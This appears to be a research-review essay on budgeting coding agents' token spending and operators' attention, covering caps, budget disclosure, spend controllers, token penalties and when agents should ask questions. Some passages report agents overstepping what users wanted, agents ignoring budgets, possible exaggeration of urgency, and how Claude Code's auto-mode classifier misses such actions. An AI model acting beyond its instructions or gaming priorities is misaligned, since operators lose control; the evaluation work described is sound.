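Even the figure of five is optimistic, because it assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals. Real agents finish early, get stuck or ask two questions in a row. With the same averages but random timing, a standard queueing model (exponentially distributed work and contact times) predicts that 3.2 of the five agents would be working at any moment instead of 4, and that an agent would wait almost four minutes for the operator. Under either assumption, the operator has hardly any time for other work, because the formula gives the largest number of agents a person can serve.

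Twelve minutes is also much longer than most agents now work alone. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within a minute and a half. If each reply takes the operator a minute, a neglect time of 20 seconds gives a fan-out of 1.3, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting. But many of these turns are quick questions about the code, and people who run agents in parallel presumably give them longer jobs. About one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

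### Asking too little

An agent that never asks anything still has limited neglect time, because only useful work counts. Its neglect time ends when it takes a wrong turn, even if the operator doesn't find out until an hour later.

Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in widescreen landscape, so somebody had to undo the change, and the original question was still unanswered. In another session, a developer asked whether a page could have pagination. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

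An ambiguous or incomplete instruction contributed to about 15% of the episodes in the study. A question at the right moment could have prevented many of these. Questions would have helped much less in the largest group, where the agent broke an instruction, because the developer had already said what they wanted. Asking more questions would therefore address only a minority of these failures, and some agents in the study already asked too many.

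*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives agents programming tasks through a simulated user instead of a full description. The user starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the requirements gradually and criticises the work along the way. The tests that decide success stay the same. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks as they did with a full description, although they used more turns and many more tokens. Because the simulated user volunteers much of the missing information, the result measures the difficulty of working from partial instructions in general, and failure to ask questions is only one possible cause.

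When an agent guesses instead of asking questions, its operator can end up spending more time on review than the answers would have taken. In an invented example, a task leaves four decisions open and the agent guesses each correctly 75% of the time, so it gets all four right in only 32% of runs. If it asks all four questions in one message, the operator spends perhaps eight minutes answering. If it guesses, the operator has to review the work a second time in 68% of runs. With a 20-minute review, that adds almost 14 minutes per run on average, even if one round of corrections is always enough. In those runs, the operator also has to explain the mistake and pay for the rewrite.

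The first review is likely to take longer as well, because the operator has to work out the agent's decisions from the code. An early wrong guess may have spread to a dozen files by then. But an agent that asked the four questions one at a time, at five minutes each, would take 20 minutes of the operator's attention and do worse than the one that guessed.

Rework is common in real projects, but the data don't show how much of it agents could have prevented by asking a question. In *SWE-chat*, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' commits, the versions they chose to save. Developers deleted about 30% without committing it, and they or the agent rewrote the rest. Some of the deleted code was probably from quick experiments that had served their purpose.

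Agents' code survived more often, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of what the developer committed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either better code or less careful review. Their security scan gives some reason to suspect less careful review, since it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the projects people hand over completely may differ from the others. Still, a developer who has written none of the code has more to review and is less likely to know where to look for problems.

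## Spending budgets that are shown, enforced or trained in

Compute is easier to budget than attention because the provider already meters it. Operators and developers can use the meter in four ways:

- Budget disclosure tells the agent how much it may spend or has left.
- A spending cap makes the harness halt the run when the tokens or money run out.
- A spend controller (a person, a program or a second model) decides whether a run may continue past its allowance.
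- A token penalty lowers the agent's score in training for each token it uses, so that the finished model is economical even without a limit.

Only a cap guarantees a maximum bill. The effect of showing an agent its budget or penalizing its token use depends on how the agent behaves, and the effect of a controller depends on how good its decisions are.

### Budget features in current products

Product documentation uses the word "budget" for features that work differently. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget that is only shown to the model. The operator sets a number of tokens for a whole run, and the model sees a countdown as it works. Anthropic calls the figure a soft hint, and nothing stops the model when the countdown reaches zero. A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed length but doesn't limit the whole run. As of June 2026, the countdown was in beta for four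 models and didn't work in Claude Code.

The countdown also doesn't track the bill, because it counts each token only once, when the model first processes it. In the earlier 100-turn run, the countdown would fall by about 200,000 while the provider charged for 10.1 million input tokens. Over 200 turns, the countdown would fall twice as far, but the cached input bill would more than triple. A model that uses the countdown to pace its work gets no sign that late turns cost more than early ones. If the operator sends a corrected figure with every request, the changed text invalidates the prompt cache and raises the bill.

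Anthropic's service for hosted agents can enforce a spending cap, as Avilla (2026) demonstrates in *Budgets*. Avilla gave a market-research agent a ten-cent cap, which its instructions didn't mention, and told it to keep researching until it was confident. The service paused the session after the agent had made 11 tool calls and spent 12 cents, before it had written anything. The agent's files and conversation survived, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed and finished at a total of $1.83. The service can also notify a supervising program, which can act as a spend controller by deciding whether to raise the cap.

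Claude Code has a dollar cap for non-interactive runs, `--max-budget-usd`. In the blog post *When the docs fall short*, the developer LinuxJedi quotes the official description and asks what the calling program receives when the cap takes effect. A script that treats a halted run as finished may pass on an incomplete fix. In Anthropic's development kit, the final message of a run records whether the task succeeded or hit a limit.

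Other limits apply to a single request or a whole organisation. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes a token limit for a Claude 4 model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly limit for Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude in Slack. The `/usage` command in Claude Code only displays a cost estimate based on list prices.

| Feature | What it does | What it covers |
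|---|---|---|
| Task budgets | Shows the agent a countdown | A whole run |
| Session budgets for hosted agents | Pauses the agent at a cap | One session, subagents included |
| `--max-budget-usd` in Claude Code | Stops the agent at a cap | One non-interactive run |
| Thinking budget on AWS | Limits reasoning tokens | One request |
| Claude Tag spend limit | Caps spending | An organisation's month |
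| `/usage` in Claude Code | Shows the operator an estimate | The session so far |

Avilla's session overshot its cap by two cents because the service checks the total only between requests. *Token Budgets*, a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, proposes a stricter method. Before each call, the harness reserves the most the call could cost, and it refuses the call if the reservation doesn't fit. If call i costs cᵢ, its reservation is rᵢ, and the budget is B, then

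Σcᵢ ≤ Σrᵢ ≤ B.

The guarantee in *Token Budgets* (2026) holds only if no reservation is too low, which requires stable prices and a provider that respects the limit on output length. Reserving enough for the longest possible output also makes small budgets awkward to use. At $20 per million output tokens, a call that may produce up to 64,000 tokens needs $1.28 in reserve, even if it produces only 200.

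A limit doesn't always end the work, either. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source harness that checks three limits before every step: the agent's own budget, a budget shared by all agents, and a maximum number of steps. The shared budget is useful for an operator who runs several agents at once. When an agent reaches the step limit, the harness summarises its work and starts a new session, so the step limit controls the length of a session, not the cost of the task.

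### A placebo test of caps and disclosure

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. The study had 5,835 runs in total. The main test used 136 short Python programs, each with one bug. It ran a model on every program four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition.

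The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The budget sentence told the agent that this was the total budget for the task and that all input and output counted toward it. Any added sentence might change a model's behaviour, so one condition replaced the budget sentence with a placebo of similar length, which said that the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Programs fixed | Tokens per run | Tokens per fixed program |
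|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget sentence | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget sentence | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per fixed program by a factor of almost twelve. Under the cap, the budget sentence did 4.4 points better than no sentence, but the placebo did 7.2 points better. Without the placebo, the experiment would have seemed to show a benefit from disclosure. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% interval for the difference from −6.2 to +0.7. Under a cap of about one attempt, it did 4.2 points worse, and the interval just excluded zero. A countdown on every turn did no better than an irrelevant line on every turn.

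It isn't clear why an irrelevant sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues think any addition to the instructions may shift the model's output, but they tried only one placebo, and it mentioned an evaluation, which may itself have had an effect.

The cap was less beneficial than its twelvefold saving suggests. Per 100 programs, the uncapped agent used about 946,000 more tokens and fixed 20 more programs, or roughly 47,000 tokens per additional fix. Even if these were all output tokens at $20 per million, each additional fix would cost 95 cents. By the stopping rule, an operator should pay that for almost any bug worth fixing.

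The uncapped runs wasted a lot of tokens, with 136 of the 144 failures continuing until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If those 136 runs used 30,000 tokens each, they account for about three quarters of the tokens in that condition. A looser cap could probably have removed much of the waste and kept more of the fixes. On a separate set of 18 small programs, the success rate was 63.0% with a cap of one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

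The result on disclosure applies to a narrow setting. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model compressed to run on ordinary processors. A smaller model fixed 11.1% of a set of programs without a cap and none with one. On each turn, the main model wrote out a complete program and learned only how many hidden tests it passed. It had no files to read selectively and no tests to skip, so it could do little with a budget figure except write less. The harness also discarded any program whose text took the run past the cap, and some of those programs may have been correct. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test on full code repositories with a leading commercial model, but they could not afford to.

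### Agents in charge of their own budgets

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) reports tests with larger models on longer tasks. Ramp sells spend-management products to companies, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spend control belongs outside the agent. The main agent, GPT-5.4, worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent with 50,000 tokens per task.

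Ramp first added a live budget counter to the prompt and warned that the task would fail if the agent went over. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns hardly changed. They also didn't change when Ramp told agents that every token would lower their score. Ramp then gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

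An agent can take a budget into account without mentioning it, so the unchanged spending is better evidence than the lack of any mention, but Ramp publishes no figures for that spending. The unused tool is stronger evidence, because a request carried no penalty and could have kept a run from being cut off. An agent that planned around its limit would probably have made at least one request.

Next, Ramp made the agent choose whether to continue when it reached the budget limit. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt listed "approve" and "deny" as equal options. The wording of the question doesn't change the chance of success, so at least some of these decisions had little to do with that chance. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since an extension can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

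### Why a count of tool calls worked better

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit from showing the agent its budget, using the same harness and benchmark. They limited tool calls instead of tokens. Their Budget Tracker gives the agent a short guide to spending at the start, then shows how many calls it has used and has left after each call. They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks.

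| Limit on tool calls | Solved without tracker | Solved with tracker | Calls used without tracker | Calls used with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | not reported | 50.7 | not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The tracker hardly changed the number of calls agents made. Without it, they used an average of 46 out of 50, so many must have hit the limit. Raising the limit from 50 to 70 added fewer than eight calls on average but raised the success rate by 26 points, which suggests that the lower limit cut off many runs shortly before they would have succeeded. The tracker probably helped because agents that could see they were near the limit submitted a patch in time.

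That would also explain why showing the agent its budget had no effect in Nabi and colleagues' study. Their harness tested each program automatically unless the cap stopped it, so the agent couldn't run out of budget by putting off a submission. This doesn't explain Ramp's result, though, because Ramp's agents also had to submit before the limit.

The choice of unit may explain some of the conflict. An agent can count a test run as one call in advance, but models are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. Nabi and colleagues make the same point and propose repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds. None of the three studies compares token budgets with call budgets under otherwise identical conditions.

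The prompts also differed in that Ramp's contained a number and a threat, while Liu and colleagues' contained a plan for using the budget. Their version for web-search agents recommends broad exploration while at least 70% of the budget remains, more precise searches below that, a single focused query below 30%, and almost no further use of the budget below 10%. The coding version adapts the same text. Even without a counter, an agent might benefit from advice to explore first and finish in good time.

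Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so they can't rule this out. If an irrelevant sentence added 7 points here, as it did for Nabi and colleagues, it would account for less than half of the 18.6-point gain. But the tracker adds much more than one sentence, and repeats some of it after every call, so the added text alone could have a larger effect. A fair placebo would include the same advice and the same number of messages, but no budget figures.

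Showing an agent its budget can also make it spend more. Without the tracker, a search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 searches per question when it was allowed 100. With a limit of 10, adding the tracker raised the agent's cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents and its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, which is a reasonable trade for hard questions. The 31% cost reduction that Liu and colleagues attribute to the tracker comes from comparing a tracked agent limited to 10 calls of each kind with an untracked one allowed 100.

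### Letting a separate controller decide

Ramp proposes freezing the agent when it reaches its token limit and letting another model decide whether it may continue. This controller receives the task, the number of tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress.

Ramp tested six models as controllers on 100 stalled runs, half of which would succeed with more tokens. A controller scored 1 for approving a run that succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for denying either, so it should approve only runs with a better than even chance of success. In two further conditions, the controller also received a colleague's recommendation, which was always right in one and always wrong in the other.

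| Controller | Correct on runs that would succeed | Correct on runs that would fail | Correct overall | Correct after bad advice | Correct after good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 40% | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 48% | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Opus 4.6 | 58% | 52% | 55% | 52% | 64% |
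| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 62% | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved in almost every case, but the overall approval rates in its own table range only from 53% to 59% across the six models. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail. The controllers were mostly unable to tell the two kinds of run apart, which is a different fault from optimism. With 100 runs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better.

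All six made the right decision every time when Ramp told them the particular task's chance of success. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't estimate the probability from a summary of the work. A forecaster trained on past runs might therefore help more than a stronger language model.

Of the six models, all but Opus 4.6 followed a colleague's advice most of the time. Deferring can be reasonable for a model that is right only 55% of the time on its own, since the colleague may know more. But a warning that the advice could be wrong helped only slightly. In practice, the advice might come from the agent requesting to continue, so it makes sense to keep that agent's claims out of the controller's prompt.

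Ramp's scoring rule also requires a much higher chance of success to justify approving a run than most operators would. It counts a denial as half a success, which amounts to assuming that finishing a run costs half the value of a fix. Suppose instead that a fix is worth $40 and finishing a run costs $3. Approving all 100 runs would produce 50 fixes and a net gain of $1,700. Opus 4.7, the most accurate controller, approved 36 of the runs that would succeed and 19 of those that would fail, for a net gain of $1,275. Its choices would beat approving every run only if finishing a run cost more than about $12.

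The controller looks more useful, compared with approving everything, when few stalled runs can succeed. If only 10 of 100 runs would succeed and Opus 4.7 judged them with the same accuracy, its decisions would gain about $164, compared with $100 for approving everything. An operator should therefore find out how often extended runs succeed before paying for a second model to judge them.

### Charging for every action

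Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, built a programming contest called USACOArena in which agents pay for tokens, hints, tests and time from one budget of credits. Each contest has 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. A run continues while

C_action + αT ≤ C_limit,

where C_action is the cost of the agent's tokens, hints and tests, T is the elapsed time, and α is the price of time. Tokens from expensive models cost more credits. A wrong submission also incurs a penalty, which affects the final ranking but doesn't use up the budget.

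Agents see their remaining credits every turn but have little reason to save any, because the contest ranks them by score and uses credits only to break ties. It therefore tests how well an agent allocates a fixed budget, not whether it would stop once further work isn't worth the credits. Time didn't count against agents in the main comparison of models, because Zhou and colleagues set α to zero to avoid penalising network delays.

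Gemini 2.5 Pro won about 70% of its contests against GPT-5-Codex, although GPT-5-Codex's best score was higher, at 29 points out of 54 to Gemini's 19. Gemini attempted many problems and accepted more wrong answers, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was likely to get right and left points unclaimed. Weaker agents often spent their credits on problems far beyond their ability and neglected easier ones. Even an agent that can always see its balance can use its budget badly by being too cautious or too ambitious.

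In one contest, halving the budget from 20 million credits to 10 million cut Gemini's average score from 13.2 to 8.3, while doubling it left the score at about 13.0. Instructions to compete aggressively raised the score only to 14.7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' ability limited them more than the budget did. That is plausible for these 2025 models at the larger budgets, but newer models may benefit more from extra credits.

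In a smaller test, teams of Codex agents did lose credits as time passed. A team that ran as many agents as possible in parallel finished quickly but scored only 3, because the agents spent much of their budget on messages to each other. A team that worked in sequence scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A team told to balance parallel and sequential work according to its remaining budget also scored 8, in a fraction of that time. This supports giving agents a spending strategy as well as showing them their remaining credits. But every agent in the arena could see its credits, so the study can't isolate the effect of displaying them.

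### A price on tokens in training

A developer can make cost part of the agent's objective by training on the score

R = S − λT,

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of tokens and λ is the price of one token. To match the operator's utility, λ should equal the dollar price of a token divided by the dollar value of success. A run that costs $3.40 on a $40 fix should lose 0.085 points. The same run on a $4 fix should lose 0.85, which removes most of the reward for succeeding. A single λ for all tasks will therefore make the agent too stingy on valuable work or too generous on trivial work.

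Training tasks don't usually come with a dollar value, so a developer needs another way to set λ. One is to train with several prices and choose a point on the resulting curve of success against tokens. Another is to choose a minimum success rate s₀ and adjust the price during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(s − s₀)).

Here s is the current success rate and η is a small step size. The price rises while s is above the required minimum and falls when s drops below it.

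A fixed penalty per token also affects large tasks much more than small ones, even when the agent works efficiently on both. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the tokens in a run by the average for successful runs on the same task. Its training method, HERO, rewards success and efficiency at several levels of detail, and the paper claims a favourable trade-off between the two.

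Test-based rewards with no penalty for token use are still common in published work. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing reported bugs, and other signals, such as similarity to a known fix, only to supplement them.

Training an agent to succeed more often can save tokens, because it then needs fewer attempts. *FC-SWE* (2026) measured how many tokens an untrained model and two trained versions of it needed to solve a given share of 500 tasks. The harness allowed several attempts per task and stopped at the first success.

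| Model | Attempts allowed, to solve 50% | Tokens per task | Attempts allowed, to solve 60% | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 8.22 million | 10 | 13.57 million |
| Standard group-comparison training (GRPO) | 3 | 4.39 million | 5 | 6.29 million |
| FC-SWE training | 2 | 3.15 million | 4 | 5.08 million |

At the 50% level, standard training saved 47% of the tokens and FC-SWE saved 62%. The true savings may be slightly larger, because some token records for the untrained model were missing. But these figures apply only if someone can recognise the first success and stop there. An operator with unreliable tests would have to run more attempts or accept some wrong fixes.

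### Finishing too soon

A token penalty can teach an agent to skip useful work when the training tests don't reward that work. In an earlier example, $3 of extra testing raised the chance of a correct $40 fix from 60% to 75%, which was worth $6 to the operator. If limited training tests detect only a third of this improvement, the extra work adds 0.05 to the score but the token penalty subtracts 0.075, so training discourages the work even though λ is set correctly. This would worsen the early stopping that Fu described.

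Tasks where every attempt fails cause a different problem. Suppose four attempts cost $1, $3, $5 and $9, and all fail. Without a cost penalty, they all score the same, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. With a penalty, the cheapest failure scores best, and training makes the agent more likely to give up early.

Even a low price can have a strong effect, because many versions of this training divide each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. At a value of $40 per fix, the four failures receive advantages of about +1.2, +0.5, −0.2 and −1.5. In a group of two passes and two failures with no penalty, each pass would receive +1 and each failure −1, so the agent learns to quit a hopeless task about as strongly as it learns to solve a feasible one. The operator wants this if the task is impossible, but some tasks are merely too hard for the model at that stage of training.

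A developer can avoid this by penalizing token use only in successful attempts. The agent then learns to solve tasks with fewer tokens without learning to give up, but it has no incentive to stop when it is stuck. Long failed runs were a large part of the waste in the placebo experiment. A spending cap can limit those runs without changing what the agent learns, as long as developers don't train it under the same cap.

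Visible limits can have a similar effect on a finished model. Anthropic warns that if the countdown a model sees starts clearly too low for the task, the model may refuse, do a much smaller version, or stop with a partial result. One example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum Anthropic allows, for several hours of coding. It recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, starting with a budget that covers 99% of those tasks, and then testing higher and lower ones.

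## Attention budgets and the decision to interrupt

An attention budget explicitly limits or penalizes an agent's interruptions, according to how often and why it interrupts its operator. Setting one requires estimates of how likely the agent is to guess wrong, how serious a wrong guess would be, and how much a question would disturb the operator.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent's reading of a request is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L in rework, and a question costs a in attention. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

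(1 − p) · L > a.

Suppose a wrong guess costs $20 and interrupting the operator costs $5. If the agent is 70% likely to be right, asking saves $6 of expected rework, so the agent should ask. At 80%, asking saves only $4, so it should guess. The break-even probability is 1 − a/L, where a is the cost of interrupting and L is the cost of a wrong guess, or 75% in this example. This assumes that the operator's answer always settles the matter. If it does so only 80% of the time, asking in the 70% case saves $4.80, which is less than the interruption costs, so the agent should guess.

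The break-even confidence level rises with the cost of a wrong guess. If a wrong guess costs $200, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 75% confident" is therefore right for only one ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a wrong guess.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for when an agent should ask a question. A question's value is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question's value exceeds that burden. A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action, however uncertain the agent is.

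Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game that mixed low stakes (naming an animal, worth 1 point) with high stakes (diagnosing a disease, worth 10). With a small penalty per question, the rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalty sizes, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tasks involved coding, and the researchers set the penalties themselves.

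The operator may also correct a wrong guess afterwards. If the correction takes $3 of effort, a $5 question isn't worth asking even when the agent is guessing between two equally likely readings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting and receiving a correction later. When simulated users could correct its answers with little effort, it often found no benefit in asking. On a household planning task without such corrections, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, and satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences compared with that model's 44%. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

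### Horvitz's models of attention

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

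The choice depends on the value of each option when the user wants help and when they don't. These values are invented:

| Option | User wants the calendar | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The program weights each row by the probabilities and picks the highest total. Here it should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 60%, and open the calendar above 60%. If the user is busy, both values for asking drop by 0.2 and the others stay the same. Asking is then never the best option, and the program should open the calendar above 43% and otherwise do nothing. When interruptions are more disruptive, the program should guess in some cases where it would have asked, and do nothing in others.

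LookOut's timing also took the user's attention into account. It waited before offering help, and waited longer if the email was long, because people want to finish reading first. If the user ignored a question, the program waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper from the same year by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (the online copy is dated 2013), balances the cost of interrupting someone with an email alert against the cost of deferring the message. It infers both costs from the person's activity and the message's content. The simplest such estimate weights the cost in each possible state by the probability of that state. For example, an interruption might cost $8 when a developer is concentrating and $2 when they are between tasks. If recent activity suggests a 60% chance that they are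 concentrating and a 40% chance that they are between tasks, the expected cost is $5.60.

Horvitz's approach gives a consistent way to use such figures, but someone still has to supply the $8 and the $2.

### Six ways to limit interruptions

The designs in this table need different information, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design | What it needs to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of questions | How many questions the agent has asked | Experiments outside coding, with a fixed number of questions |
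| Batching | Which questions will come up | A coding benchmark that found serial questions inefficient |
| Waiting for a pause | Whether the operator is busy, and what delay costs | Models of email alerts; experiments on late answers |
| Questions that don't block work | Which work doesn't depend on the answer | Indirect, from the same experiments on late answers |
| Stated default answers | A safe default, and whether the operator will read it | A proposal |
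| One queue for many agents | Every agent's questions and their urgency | A proposal, though some products have parts of it |

A quota is the easiest to enforce, because the harness only has to count, but it requires the agent to predict questions that haven't arisen, which is difficult. Suppose an agent has one question left and could use it for the $6 question above, for a net gain of $1. If there is a 10% chance that a $40 question will come up later, using the last question now gives up an expected $3.50, so the agent should save it. A price avoids this problem because the agent can still ask the $40 question for $5, whatever it asked before. Dong and colleagues' comparison included agents that always asked a set number of questions, and the right number varied with the task and the cost of asking.

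Batching questions saves the operator time because they share one interruption. In the earlier example, four separate questions took 20 minutes and four together took eight, which fits four minutes per interruption plus one minute per question. Once the agent has decided to interrupt, each further question costs $1 at $60 an hour, so the $4 question that wasn't worth asking alone is now worth including. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with ambiguous instructions, found that agents asking one question after another were inefficient, and recommends training that penalises extra turns.

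But an agent can batch only the questions it can foresee. Some questions arise from an error message an hour into the run, and others depend on the answer to an earlier question. An agent that tries to anticipate everything may send the operator a long list of questions.

Waiting for a pause lowers the cost of the interruption but adds the cost of delay. If a question costs $8 while the operator is busy and $3 at a pause, waiting saves $5 on the interruption. If the expected wait is 20 minutes, waiting is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than 25 cents a minute. A sensible design also sets a maximum wait, because an operator who has worked for an hour without a break may not take one soon.

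How much it hurts to supply missing information late depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a set point in the run. They measured progress against the average length of runs with full instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

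| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, coding tasks | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input data, coding tasks | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input data, short tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |

In the coding tasks, late answers beat no answer every time, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. That claim does hold for missing input in the tool-use tasks. The difference may be because code is comparatively easy to rewrite. The coding results cover only 18 task variants and are noisy (an answer at 10% did better than full instructions in two rows), so the exact slopes are not very reliable. Delay also wasted work in the coding tasks, where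 the number of actions that a fully informed run wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 with an answer at 10% to 10.4 with one at 90%.

An agent can post a question, continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and use the answer when it arrives. This lets the operator, who knows best whether they are busy, choose when to respond. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which adapts ideas from coding agents to robots, describes a system with one tool that asks and waits and another that notifies without waiting. The system also stores settled answers as standing preferences so that the robot doesn't ask the same question twice.

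Gulati and colleagues' agents worked on a guess until an answer arrived, which is close to this design. But they had no indication that an answer was coming, so they couldn't postpone the parts of the task that depended on it. An agent should do better if it can identify those parts, because otherwise it would build on its guess and then have to undo the work.

With a stated default, the agent writes something like "I'll keep the old file format unless you object" and carries on. Suppose reading the note costs 50 cents, the default is right 70% of the time, and the operator reads the note in time with probability r. A correction then costs $5, and an uncorrected mistake costs $20, so the expected cost is

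$0.50 + 0.3 · [5r + 20(1 − r)].

If the operator reads 60% of such notes in time, this comes to $3.80, cheaper than asking ($5) or guessing silently ($6). If the operator reads fewer than one in three in time, asking is cheaper. The design fails when nobody saw the message and the agent treats silence as consent. Each extra note also makes the next one easier to miss. For risky actions, the agent should do nothing by default. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes such a default for unattended Claude Code runs, in which calls that need approval fail unless the operator has allowed them beforehand.

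Agents can't see each other's questions, but a shared queue can merge duplicates, apply one budget per operator instead of one per agent, and put the questions in order. To keep the total cost of waiting low, the operator should start with the question that has the highest cost of delay per minute of answering time. Suppose agent A's question takes one minute to answer and costs 10 cents for each minute it waits, while agent B's takes five minutes and costs 30 cents per minute. Answering A first costs $1.90 in delay, and answering B first costs $2.10, even though B's question costs more for each minute it waits.

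The queue needs comparable estimates from every agent, but an agent that exaggerates its urgency gets answered first. A program outside the agents should therefore set the priorities. Some of the tools for this already exist. *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code's permission features, describes setups in which a Slack bot or approval dashboard decides on tool calls asynchronously, and others that forward permission prompts to a phone. Forwarding alone doesn't save attention, because the prompts now also reach operators when they are away from their desks.

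### Automated approval of routine actions

Permission prompts are easier to automate than other questions because the operator usually has no new information to give. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic compared with its paid testers, a second model judges the actions. Anthropic describes three levels:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
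2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since the operator can review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check with written reasoning then examines only the flagged actions.

The classifier sees the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task, without interrupting anyone. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

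On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so adding the slower check reduces false alarms but increases misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

An independent test gave far worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about cleaning up branches and files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. They varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The scenarios led to 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed.

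To compare the figures, suppose 10,000 actions would each have triggered a five-second prompt, and ten of them are dangerous.

| Who decides | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions stopped | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the rate in Anthropic's study | Not measured | 1.4 of 10 | 14 hours |
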